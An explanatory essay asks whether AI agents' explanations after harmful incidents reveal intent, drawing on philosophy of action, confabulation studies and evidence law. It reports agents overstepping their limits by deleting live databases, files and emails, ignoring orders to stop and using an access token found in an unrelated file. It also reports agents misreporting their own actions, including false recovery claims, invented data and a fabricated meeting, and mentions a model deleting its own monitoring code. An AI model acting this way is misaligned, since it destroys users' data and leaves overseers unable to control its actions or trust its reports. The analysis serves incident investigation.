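# What AI agents say after causing harm, and whether it shows intent

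## What is an agent being asked when it is asked why it did harm?

In July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted a customer's live database during a freeze on code changes. According to SFist (2025), the agent later wrote that it had "panicked".

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a command line, a web browser or an email account, over many steps and with little human help. When asked about damage it has done, an agent will answer in ordinary sentences, saying for example that it guessed, misread an instruction or mistook the live system for a test copy. Such an answer is a self-explanation. Engineers may use it to look for the fault, and people who lost their data may read it as an excuse or a confession. Whether these readings are justified depends on how the agent came to write it.

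### How an agent acts, and how it answers

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, describe an agent as a model connected to tools by scaffolding, the ordinary program code that assembles the model's inputs and runs the commands the model writes. An episode is one run of an agent, from first instruction to last result. It begins when the scaffolding combines the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the tools, and the user's request into one text. The model writes a continuation, which often opens with a chain of thought (reasoning text written before or while acting), followed by a tool call, such as a database command in a fixed format. The scaffolding runs the command and adds the result, perhaps an error message or an empty table, to the text. The model then writes the next step from the longer text, and the cycle repeats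 until the model writes a closing message instead of another command.

At every step the model works from the text in its context window. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a page of developer documentation, defines the window as all the text a model can refer to while generating a response, and compares it to a working memory. Many of the company's current models have a window of up to a million tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, stay the same throughout, so they hold no record of an action such as deleting a database.

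When somebody then types "why did you do that?", the scaffolding adds the question to the text and the model writes a continuation, by the same process that earlier produced the delete command. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a paper on how to test claims about self-explanations, stresses that this is a separate computation which starts from the answer already given. It need not use the internal state that drove the decision, and could build a plausible story from the visible answer alone. The paper also warns sceptics that when an explanation leaves out a known cause, the explaining computation may have ignored that cause or used it without naming it, and the two look the same from outside. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether models have access to the causes of their own decisions.

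Some of the conversation may be gone by the time an agent is asked why it did harm, and its reasoning is often the first part removed. On Anthropic's older models, the interface strips earlier reasoning when a new user message begins a new turn, while Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models keep it by default. Similarly, GPT-5.6 keeps reasoning from previous turns by default, while OpenAI's earlier models do not. On an older model, asking "why?" therefore starts the turn that removes the reasoning, and the model answers with the delete command in its context but not the reasoning that led to it. OpenAI's interface also drops the old reasoning when a developer switches to another family of models mid-conversation. In that case, the model that answers as "I" is not the one that performed the act.

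An agent loses more context in long episodes. Anthropic's *Compaction* describes a feature that summarises a conversation once it passes a set length, by default 150,000 tokens, and then discards everything before the summary. Under the default instruction, the model writes down whatever would help it continue the task, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc." The summary may mention why the agent chose one command over another, but the instruction doesn't require this. Developers can also clear old tool results, which removes information the agent had in view when it acted. In a fresh session, the model has only what the questioner pastes in, so it explains its own log much as it would explain another agent's.

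Agents may fill such gaps with confabulation, a term from neuropsychology. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) describes patients with certain brain lesions who give fluent, confident reasons for their behaviour that are not the real reasons. They believe what they say, so they are not lying. The paper claims only a structural likeness between these patients and language models, which is sensible because the idea is useful without settling whether a model believes anything. For an agent, a confabulation is a sincere-sounding explanation composed without access to the real cause. It can still be right by luck. If most accidental deletions happen because an agent mistakes the live system for a test copy, a model that guesses that cause will often be right. A faithful explanation names the factors that actually drove the behaviour.

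### The claims inside an explanation

In an invented example, an agent writes, "I deleted the orders table. I thought I was connected to the test copy. I was trying to clear a failed update. This was a serious breach of your instructions. I will ask before deleting anything again." Each sentence makes a different kind of claim, though together they read as one apology.

| Kind of claim | In the invented message | What could check it |
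|---|---|---|
| What happened | The agent deleted the orders table | The log of commands and results |
| What the agent knew | It took the database for the test copy | The log, in part: it shows which information the agent had received |
| What moved it | It wanted to clear a failed update | Reruns of the situation with that factor changed |
| How bad it was | A serious breach of instructions | The instructions and the damage |
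| What it will do next | Ask before deleting | Its behaviour in later episodes |

The sentence about the orders table describes events, so a good log is enough to check it. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep the complete inputs and outputs of every component, including the model's reasoning text, because public incident databases usually lack them. The agent's explanation of why it acted gives reasons, which can't be checked from a log alone. The claim about knowledge can be partly checked. If a log shows that the words "production database" appeared in the agent's context ten steps before the deletion, then the agent did receive the information, but the log can't show that those words affected its choice of command.

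"I misread the instruction" is also vaguer than it sounds. Ezell and colleagues sort agents' errors into four types, and the phrase could cover at least two of them. The agent may have missed the line that forbade changes (an error of observation), or seen it but not understood that a deletion counts as a change (an error of understanding). The other two types are errors of decision-making, such as understanding the rule but choosing badly among the options, and errors of execution, such as choosing well but typing the wrong table name. Ezell and colleagues use these types to label visible flaws in behaviour, without assuming a human-like mind behind them, so an investigator can treat the labels as hypotheses to test.

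The agent's judgment of how bad the deletion was deserves the least weight as evidence of what caused it. Any reader of the transcript could write that judgment, including a model that had no part in the deletion.

### Sought harm and accidental harm

People who ask an agent "why?" after a loss mostly want to know whether it meant to cause it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intent by the agent's choices alone, without reference to an inner life. An agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that action been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to light the fire, so he intended to collect the money. He would still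 want to light it if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

In simplified form, the condition is

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π′, with Y held as it was under π]

where U is the agent's utility (a number for how well things go by its own goals), π is what it did, π′ is something else it could have done, and Y is the set of outcomes in question. The left side is what the agent could expect from its actual course. The right side is what it could expect from the alternative if the outcomes Y came about regardless. When the inequality holds, and holds for no smaller set of outcomes, Y was the reason for choosing π over π′. The last clause keeps mere side effects out.

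Sought harm is harm that an agent brings about because it serves one of the agent's goals, so the behaviour would tend to stop if the harm no longer served that goal. It does not require malice. Ward and colleagues also count the necessary steps towards a goal as intended. For example, a robot that resists being switched off so that it can fetch the coffee intends to resist. Accidental harm comes from a mistake, a false belief or a misread instruction, and serves none of the agent's goals. Suppose an agent wipes the live orders table because it takes it for the test copy. If the live table were certain to be lost anyway, the agent would have just as much reason to run its command, because the test copy would still need clearing.

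The definition also has a behavioural version that needs no testimony from the agent. Researchers guarantee the outcome in advance and see whether the agent changes course. In the video game CoinRun, one trained agent seemed to be pursuing the coin at the end of each level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it still ran to the end, so by this criterion it had not intended to get the coin. The two versions are strictly equivalent only for an agent that does the best thing for its goals under every such change, and real models do not meet that condition.

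Some harm fits neither description. Bob knew that the car would burn. English-speaking lawyers call causing a side effect knowingly oblique intent, and *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) notes that the law treats a side effect as intended when it was extremely likely. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) also uses knowledge to classify harm. It calls harm misalignment when an AI system knowingly causes it against its developer's intent, and a mistake when the system did not know. For example, an agent running a power grid makes a mistake if it overloads a line without being aware that the line needs maintenance. By this definition, an agent that knowingly destroys a customer's records to finish a job is misaligned, even if it only needed the table to be empty and the customer's loss did not help it reach its goal.

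In 2026, Anthropic reviewed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. It found that the models were willing to keep pursuing the task even when this could lead to harm, which it called recklessness. Anthropic had at first attributed the incidents largely to the models' false belief that the targets were simulated. It later wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

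### One episode and the policy behind it

"Why did you do it?" also combines two questions that need different evidence. The first is what caused this particular act. The second is about the policy, meaning what the trained model tends to do in each situation.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post about investigating models after a bad action, shows why the difference matters. Suppose a company catches its model deleting the code that monitors it. If the model was confused, perhaps because it was trying to make a program run faster, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. A model that meant to escape monitoring would work around the filter. The company needs to know whether the behavior comes from a robust disposition or depends on the details of one setting, and the deletion alone is consistent with both.

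Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so identical instructions can lead to different episodes. The same post reports a test in which Kimi K2 Thinking had a small coding job blocked by many old errors. It could fix them all or use a workaround that broke its instructions, and it used the workaround in 13% of runs. Someone who asks about one of those runs may be told that there were too many errors to fix, but there were just as many in the other 87%. A random token choice early in the reasoning may partly explain why that run differed, while the tendency to cut corners belongs to the policy and only shows up across many runs.

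One answer can also be worrying when the other is not. An accident may come from a dangerous policy, such as a habit of guessing a table's name instead of checking it. An agent may also seek to cause harm in one episode because of a single odd sentence in its prompt, but hardly ever do so otherwise.

### What a statement is worth as evidence

Because a self-explanation may be a confabulation, it is tempting to throw it out, and just as tempting to believe it when it sounds contrite. Probability theory offers a better measure, the likelihood ratio:

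P(statement | harm sought) / P(statement | harm accidental)

The likelihood ratio of a statement is how often an agent would make it if the agent had sought the harm, divided by how often the agent would make it if the harm was an accident. Multiplying the earlier odds that the agent sought the harm by this ratio gives the odds after the statement. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and the further the ratio is from 1, in either direction, the stronger the evidence.

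Suppose, using invented figures, that before anyone questions an agent, the probability that it sought the harm is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that agents write "I misread the instruction" after 80% of sought harms and 90% of accidental ones. If the agent writes this, we multiply the odds by 0.80 / 0.90, or about 0.89, and the probability that it sought the harm falls from 10% to about 9%.

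At these rates, agents sought the harm in 100 of 1,000 incidents and caused it by accident in the other 900. The excuse appears in 80 of the first group and 810 of the second, so 9% of the 890 agents that offer it sought the harm. Of the 110 agents that don't offer it, 20 sought the harm, or 18%. An investigator therefore learns more from the excuse's absence than from its presence. The excuse would be strong evidence of an accident only if agents that sought the harm rarely used it. If they used it 10% of the time, and agents that caused harm by accident still used it 90% of the time, hearing it would lower the probability that the harm was sought from 10% to just over 1%.

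Both halves of the ratio describe how a model talks after harm, which is a fact about its policy. If training has taught it to apologise and offer an innocent reason whatever happened, both halves will be high and the ratio will be close to 1, however sincere the words sound. The starting odds must come from other evidence. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten cases of alarming behaviour that turned out to have benign explanations. They are a reason not to presume guilt, but they were selected to make that point, so they can't show how often alarming behaviour is benign. The ratio also depends on which question the statement is used to answer. "I will ask before deleting anything again" might be very weak evidence about what caused the deletion and still be good evidence about the policy, provided that models that write it do go on to ask.

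Whether a statement is true is a separate question from whether it is evidence of intent. Suppose an agent writes "I never touched the live database" and the log shows that it did. The statement is false, but if agents write it after 30% of sought harms and 3% of accidental ones (again invented figures), the ratio is 10 and the probability that the harm was sought rises from 10% to about 53%. "I ran the delete command" may be true and still leave the probability at 10%, because an agent would write it equally often in either case. Similarly, an agent's true claim that it misread its instruction is weak evidence that the harm was accidental if agents that read the instruction correctly and ignored it say the same.

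## What did agents say in the known incidents, and did the records agree?

Outsiders can compare what an agent said with what happened in seven incidents between March 2025 and July 2026. The public record usually consists only of some screenshots from the person who lost the data, a command or two, and a statement from the company that sold the tool. Outsiders can often use these to check what the agent did, but rarely why it did it.

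### False reports about the damage

The Replit agent's claim about recovering the data is easier to check than its well-known statement that it had "panicked". During the code freeze, the agent deleted the database of a customer, Jason Lemkin, who founded a community for software companies. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Fortune reports that when Lemkin questioned the agent, it admitted to running commands without permission and said it had panicked when database searches returned nothing. It also told him that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, would not work.

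Lemkin got the data back, although the agent had said recovery was impossible. The Stack quotes Replit's quick-start guide, which lists "any database changes" among the things a rollback reverses. According to SFist, Replit attributed the agent's claim to hallucination, while Lemkin thought the agent had either invented the answer or not known about the option. An agent that wanted the data gone might call recovery impossible, but so might one that had no information about rollbacks, so the false claim is weak evidence about intent. The agent's statement that it had "destroyed months of work in seconds" is also doubtful, since The Stack describes the project as a quickly built test. The OECD incident monitor's AI-written entry, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data*, still refers to "permanent data loss".

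Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion. The panic is harder to assess because, as The Stack notes, Lemkin did not post his exact prompts or the whole sequence of events. A full log would show whether the queries came back empty before the deletion or because of it. The empty results may have looked like a fault and prompted the deletion, but only if they came first. Lemkin also accused the agent of inventing reports and user data to cover up the deletion. Deliberate concealment would be better evidence of intent than the deletion, but language models also invent data when there is nothing to conceal.

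Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line agent, lost a user's files in the same month. Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, had asked it to rename a folder and move the contents into a new one. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) summarises his reconstruction. The agent's command to create the new folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. The Windows move command renames a file if the destination doesn't exist, so each file took the same new name and overwrote the one before it, until only the last was left.

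The agent blamed its "gross incompetence". In a longer statement, which a user copied into a forum thread on frontpage, it said that the folder command had "likely failed silently", which agrees with Gupta's reconstruction. It also said that the move commands had sent the files "to an unknown location", but by Gupta's account the files no longer existed. Anyone who believed the agent might have searched the disk for them.

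The agent also said that it had misinterpreted the moves as successful, and its behaviour supports this. When Gupta asked it to undo the changes, it tried to fetch the files back from the folder that had never existed. It would have had little reason to look there if it had known the folder was missing. The attempt is better evidence of an accident than the apology, because the agent was still trying to complete a task and was not yet explaining itself. Gupta also gave a more useful diagnosis than "gross incompetence" when he pointed out that the agent never checked whether the folder existed after trying to create it.

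### Confessions that fit the command

In other incidents, the agent described the damage correctly. A Greek photographer, whom the press called Tassos M, was using Google's Antigravity coding platform to build a program for sorting photos. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433* (2026) dates the data loss to 27 November 2025 and gives the command, `rmdir /s /q d:\`, which deletes everything on the D drive without asking for confirmation.

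Tassos asked the agent whether he had given it permission to delete all the files. The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) quotes the agent's reply that he "absolutely did not". The agent added that its command to clear the project cache (temporary files) "appears to have incorrectly targeted the root of your D: drive". The command confirms the target but doesn't show how the path to one project folder became the path to a whole drive, and the agent didn't explain this either. Google said only that it was investigating.

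The agent's answer about permission also left out that Tassos had switched on Turbo mode, which lets the agent run commands without asking. He had given up his chance to stop the command before it ran, though he hadn't agreed to lose his drive. He publicly accepted some of the responsibility, while the agent accepted all of it in reply to a question that invited it to.

Claude Opus 5 wiped a personal website's live database in July 2026 and reported it without being asked, according to Antipov (2026), *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, a Russian news report based on the developer's Reddit post. The developer wanted help with some of the site's pages and gave the agent direct access to the database, with freedom to run commands and fix problems. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares versions of a database's structure. To do this, the Prisma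 software empties and rebuilds a scratch database, called the shadow database. The agent had given Prisma the live database's address as the shadow database, so Prisma emptied the live one.

Prisma reset all 22 tables. It rebuilt the database from outdated files, so two tables missing from those files disappeared. A few minutes later, the agent wrote that it had to stop and check for damage. It then told the developer that the database was destroyed and took the blame.

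The damage matched this report, which wasn't prompted by a question. The cause is less clear, because the command could have come from at least two mistakes. Claude may have confused the live system with a test system, as the article's headline says, or it may have known that the database was live but not that Prisma empties whatever database it is given as the shadow database. A warning label on the live database might have prevented the first mistake but would have made no difference to the second. The command alone also doesn't rule out that Claude knew both facts and went ahead, although it is hard to see what goal that would have served, since its job was to improve a site that needed the data. An agent could accept the blame in any of these cases.

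### What the PocketOS confession left out

On 24 April 2026, an agent took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. The founder, Jer Crane, published both the command and the agent's explanation in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing routine work in the staging environment, a test version of the software, when it found a login credential that didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the company's cloud provider, Railway. It did this with an access token, a string of characters that works like a key, which it found in a file unrelated to the task. The volume held the live customer data and its backups.

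When Crane asked why, the agent wrote, "I violated every principle I was given". It said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked whether other environments shared the volume, and had not read Railway's documentation. It also said that Crane "never asked me to delete anything".

Crane called this "the agent on the record, in writing", and much of it agrees with his evidence. The command deleted the volume, and the task had not called for a deletion. He also says the rules the agent cited are consistent with Cursor's documented instructions and his own project rules. But the agent overstated when it wrote "every principle", because the main rule it quoted bans destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, and deleting a cloud volume is not a git command. The agent argued that deleting a database was far worse than the acts listed in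 the rule. That is a sensible reading, but it doesn't show that the model read the rule that way, or used it at all, before the deletion.

The confession also doesn't mention that the agent looked through unrelated files for a token that nobody had given it for this job. The agent admitted to guessing and to skipping the documentation, which are failures of care. An investigator worried about the model's tendencies would probably want to ask about the search first, and could miss it by working from the confession instead of Crane's account.

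Other causes lay outside the agent. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it could also delete volumes, a power that all Railway tokens carried as part of their full access. Railway's interface asked for no confirmation, and Railway kept the backups in the same volume as the data. According to Heise's *AI agent deletes data*, missing security measures at Railway apparently made the disaster possible. VPNCentral's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds* reports that Railway's founder said the command had gone through an outdated entry point, which the company has since patched. Crane first fell back on a three-month-old copy of the data, but Railway later told Live Science, in *'I violated every principle I was given'*, that it had restored the data.

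Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* asked how anyone could expect the chatbot "to accurately apportion fault". This is a good objection to the agent's judgment of its own fault, which left out how Railway had designed its tokens and backups. It applies less to the agent's statements about what it did, which Crane could check against the command.

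Under the previous section's definition of intent, the agent meant to delete a volume, because that was how it tried to fix the credential problem. Losing the live data served no visible goal, so by Crane's account the agent did not seek to lose the customer records.

The agent could still have seen the risk and taken it, but the only evidence for this is its word "guessed". If it considered that the volume might be shared and went ahead, its conduct was close to the recklessness that Anthropic found in its own security tests. If it never considered this, "I guessed" describes a step that didn't happen. Reasoning text from before the command might have helped to decide between the two, but Crane's post includes none. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, also AI-written, gives the cause as "misinterpreting a routine task", which neither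 Crane nor the agent had said.

### A rule the agent may no longer have had

Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, tried the open-source agent OpenClaw on a small test inbox for weeks before giving it her real one in February 2026. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she agreed, but it deleted or archived hundreds of emails. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts and describes her screenshots, in which the agent labelled one of its commands "Nuclear option" and kept going while she typed "Do not do that" and then "STOP OPENCLAW". She had to run to the computer to end the process.

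Afterwards she reminded the agent of her instruction and asked whether it remembered. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* quotes its answer: "Yes, I remember. And I violated it."

Yue said instead that the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the summary left out her instruction. If she is right, the agent broke the rule when the rule was no longer in its context. The rule was back in its context when it answered, because her question repeated it. "Yes, I remember" makes the deletion sound like knowing disobedience, but the agent may have deleted the emails because the summary omitted her instruction.

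No one has independently checked Yue's explanation either. CoClaw's *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile* notes that there are no public session logs, no full transcript and no report from OpenClaw's developers. It adds that Yue had encouraged the agent to be proactive, which may also have contributed to the deletion.

Compaction also can't explain everything in the screenshots. Yue sent her orders to stop during the deletions, so they weren't part of the old text that the summary replaced. The software may have held them back until the agent finished, which would be a fault in the scaffolding, or the model may have received them and carried on, which would be much more worrying. Crane mentions a comparable case from December 2025, in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged this, then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's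 team attributed that to a critical bug in the feature that should have restricted the agent, which an apology from the model would not have revealed.

OpenClaw's agent also said it had saved a hard rule to its memory to show the plan, get approval, and then act. Yue could confirm that by opening the memory file. The agent's promise that "It won't happen again" is a prediction that only later runs can test.

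### An explanation built on a meeting that never happened

The agent in Anthropic's *Project Vend* did little damage, but its explanation is the only one of the seven that the record directly contradicts. Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025, with help from the evaluation company Andon Labs. On 31 March, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with Sarah, a nonexistent Andon Labs employee. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning, it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected that a language model can't wear clothes, it tried to send several emails to Anthropic's security team.

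The agent then realized it was April Fool's Day. Its notes described a meeting with security where it supposedly learned that someone had modified it, as a joke, to believe it was a person. The agent gave staff this explanation and went back to running the shop. Anthropic says no such meeting took place and no part of the episode was a joke.

Anthropic could refute this reason because it depended on an event. If the agent had said only that it was confused, there would have been nothing to look up. The false meeting was also in the agent's own notes, where it could have misled anyone who treated them as a log. An agent's notes are more of its testimony, whereas a log the scaffolding makes automatically, such as a list of messages sent and received, is independent of what the agent says.

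Anthropic knew the explanation was false but did not know the true one, even though it had built the model and run the experiment. It noted that parts of the set-up were misleading. For example, the agent had been told it was using email when it was communicating through Slack. But the company wrote that "we do not understand what exactly triggered the identity confusion".

### Why the reasons stay unchecked

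These agents made at least three false statements about events. One said that Replit could not roll back the database, but Lemkin recovered his data. Another said that Gupta's files had gone to an unknown location, and Gupta found the error by working through the commands. A third said that the security meeting had taken place, but Anthropic established that there had been no meeting.

The agents' stated reasons got much less scrutiny. None of the accounts describes anyone rerunning an incident with the suspected cause changed, such as giving the Replit agent the same task without the empty queries. This is partly because the companies could make repairs without knowing why the agents acted. Replit began to separate test databases from live ones, and Railway patched its entry point. Those repairs protect data whether an agent panicked, guessed or wanted the data gone. They are less help to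 someone deciding whether to trust the same model with a different job, where those protections may be missing.

The AI Incident Database labels the intent behind the Antigravity deletion "Unintentional". A machine assigned that label, and the category describes how the risk "is presented", so the label reflects the news reports and is not a finding about the agent.

In the forum thread about Gemini, users argued over whether to ask agents such questions at all. One user on frontpage said that an agent can only act out how a human might answer. Another replied that it can at least read its context window faster than a person can, sometimes including text that the interface hides from the user. The seven incidents partly support the second user on questions about events, since most of what the agents said about their commands was right and gave the agents' users a place to start looking.

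Reports from autumn 2026 offer even less to check. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports a developer's claim in September that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files, but the Reddit post behind the story is gone. ClawBeat's *'I broke something'* (2026) repeats a headline that quotes the agent's admission. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) reports that an agent deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality series. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* described how Claude deleted a year of William Baude's lecture notes at the University of Chicago, which he later recovered through Dropbox. Claude blamed "my own carelessness". An investigator can test almost nothing in that explanation, because it could mean a wrong path, an unchecked result or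 a misread request.

Publicised cases are not a random sample either. The agent blamed itself in six of the seven main incidents, but this doesn't show how often agents do so in general. Several of the headlines quote the apology, which suggests that a dramatic confession helps a story to spread. A dull or evasive explanation is less likely to make the news, and harm that nobody notices can't be reported at all. Larger collections don't remove the problem. The OECD's monitor gathers its cases from news sources, and *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, which lists 188 cases of damage without an attacker, comes from Cyera, a company that sells protection for AI agents. None of these sources provides the rates needed for a likelihood ratio, because nobody knows how many agents caused similar harm and said something else, or how agents that sought the harm would have explained it.

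Outsiders can check more of what an agent says when researchers publish the logs. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira et al. (2026) ran six agents for two weeks while twenty researchers made friendly and hostile requests of them, then released the session transcripts. One agent, Ash, agreed to keep a secret from its owner and destroyed its own mail server to protect the secret. Ash called this a "proportional" response, and readers can compare that description with the transcript. Ash destroyed the server as a means to its goal, which brings the case closer to sought harm than any of the seven incidents, though Ash apparently meant well. The sample is still not random, since some of the researchers were trying to make the agents fail.

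The table sets each agent's stated reason beside the public record.

| Incident | Stated reason | What the record shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, March–April 2025 | Someone had modified it as an April Fool's joke | There was no joke and no meeting with security | What set off the confusion |
| Replit, July 2025 | It panicked at empty queries | The agent deleted the data; recovery was possible, though it said otherwise | Whether the empty queries came first, and whether they mattered |
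| Gemini CLI, July 2025 | It took failed commands for successful ones | By the user's reconstruction, the files overwrote one another; the agent then looked for them in a folder that didn't exist | Why it missed the failure |
| Antigravity, November 2025 | A command to clear the cache hit the wrong target | The command named the whole D drive; Turbo mode let it run without approval | How the path came to be wrong |
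| OpenClaw inbox, February 2026 | It remembered the rule and violated it | The agent acted without approval and kept going after orders to stop | Whether compaction removed the rule, and whether the stop orders reached the model |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | It guessed that the deletion would affect only staging | The agent used a token from an unrelated file; Railway asked for no confirmation | Whether it considered the risk to live data |
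| Claude Opus 5 website database, July 2026 | It was to blame | The agent gave Prisma the live database as a scratch copy | Whether it mistook the database or misunderstood the command |

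## Why do a person's words after the act count as evidence, and does that carry over to agents?

When a person explains a loss by saying "I guessed" or "I panicked", listeners usually give the words some weight because they assume that people know what they were trying to do. Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) is the best-known philosophical defence of this assumption. It defines intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. A person can reject the question by answering "I did not know I was doing that". The same act can be described in many ways, and a person may know they are doing it under some descriptions but not others. If the agent that wiped a website's database in July 2026 didn't know what Prisma does to a shadow database, it intentionally compared two database structures but unintentionally emptied the live database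 with the same command.

Someone who says "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled" gives what Anscombe called a mental cause, but no purpose. The Replit agent's "I panicked" is the same kind of answer. Even if it were true, we still wouldn't know what the deletion was for, because people who panic can break things by accident or destroy evidence on purpose.

Anscombe also held that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing themselves. She imagined a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Thompson (1998), in *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)*, explains that when a list doesn't match the basket, the detective changes his list, while the shopper changes what is in the basket. A person's statement of intention is like the shopper's list because it guided the action. When an agent reads its own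 log and works out why it must have deleted a table, its account is like the detective's list. Philosophers still dispute how far this knowledge without observation extends. *Understanding "Practical Knowledge"* defends much of Anscombe's view but denies that people always know what they are intentionally doing in this way.

Anscombe also thought that the facts limit what speakers can claim about their intentions. In her best-known example, a man pumps poisoned water into a house and says that he didn't care about the poison and was only doing his job. For this to be believable, pumping must be his usual job, and he must not have done anything outside it to help the poisoning along. An investigator can apply the same check to an agent without relying on what it writes. The PocketOS agent went outside its assigned work when it searched for an access token.

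### Having a reason and acting on it

In *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), Donald Davidson argued that a reason explains why someone acted only if it caused the act. He described a reason as a favourable attitude towards some kind of action together with a belief that this action is of that kind. People can have a reason for doing something, and do it, but not for that reason. Suppose a clerk deletes a colleague's file. She knows the file is out of date, and she also resents the colleague. Either fact would make sense of the deletion, but perhaps only the resentment led her to delete it. Davidson was arguing against a view common at the time, that reasons can't be causes. *Interpreting Anscombe's Intention §32ff* notes that Anscombe rejected the causal theory that became dominant after him.

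A person can give a false reason for an act even when the other facts she states are true. A clerk might say of a file, "I deleted it because it was out of date." She did delete it, and she knew at the time that it was out of date, but that wasn't why she deleted it. Nothing in the computer's records would contradict her. The same problem arises when an agent says it deleted a volume because it guessed the volume belonged to staging.

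*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* requires a similar link in language models, which it calls a basing relation: the action must rest on the explanation offered for it. In its experiments, models tuning a compiler (the software that turns code into a runnable program) often chose settings that worked but gave the wrong explanation of why. Their success rate was 31 percentage points higher than their rate of correct explanation. When models adjusted the settings for training another model, the rate of correct explanation was 30 points higher than the success rate. The explanations were equally coherent in both tasks. They were explanations of how software behaves, so the experiments don't measure whether a model knows its own reasons, but they do show that a fluent explanation can be disconnected from the action it accompanies.

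### What courts infer from confessions and lies

US courts generally exclude hearsay, meaning an out-of-court statement offered to prove what it asserts, because nobody can cross-examine the speaker about it. Lawyers often speak of "admissions against interest", a phrase that confuses two ways around this rule. The first lets a litigant use the opposing party's own words against that party, whether or not they were damaging when spoken. The party must have made the statement, or have authorised or adopted someone else's. The second covers an absent witness whose statement was so damaging to the witness's money, property or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. It relies on the speaker having something to lose and knowing what happened.

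In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court limited the hearsay exception for absent witnesses' confessions to the parts that incriminate the speaker. The Court reasoned that mixing falsehood with truth is an effective way to lie, and that a damaging truth can make the falsehood beside it more persuasive. This reasoning applies well to agents' confessions. If an agent says "I deleted the orders table, but I took it for the test copy", its admission that it deleted the table doesn't support its claim that it did so by mistake.

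Courts also let juries treat a false excuse as a sign of guilt, on the theory that an innocent person would not need to invent one. This inference assumes that the speaker remembers the truth and fears it. In *R v Lucas* (1981), the English Court of Appeal required that the lie be deliberate, concern a material issue, come from a realisation of guilt and a fear of the truth, and be proven false by independent evidence. The court warned that people also lie out of shame or to bolster a just cause. The Replit agent's false claim about rollbacks was material, and independent evidence proved it false, but nothing on the public record shows that the agent knew it was false or feared the truth.

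### People invent reasons too

Psychologists have found that human explanations often fail in the way Davidson's gap allows. In a study described in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to pick the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. No shopper mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked directly. In several other experiments the paper discusses, participants' explanations were much like the guesses of outsiders who had only read a description of the situation. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that participants were largely drawing on the same common theories of why people do things that the outsiders held.

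Split-brain patients provide a more extreme case. Surgeons had cut the main connection between the halves of these patients' brains to treat epilepsy. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one patient, P.S., a chicken's claw that only his speaking left hemisphere could see and a snow scene that only his right hemisphere could see. He then pointed to related pictures, a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. Asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The hemisphere that answered had seen the hand choose the shovel but had never seen the snow. Such patients are few, and their brains are unusual, but a model is in a similar position when it can read its command without having access to what produced it.

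Healthy people can do something similar. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. They then asked participants to explain their choices, but sometimes used a conjuring trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected. Participants noticed no more than 26% of the swaps. Many defended the choice they hadn't made, and one man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had originally picked wore none. The researchers compared explanations of real and swapped choices for emotion, detail and certainty and found no clear difference. This is a reason to doubt that people can recognise an honest explanation by its tone.

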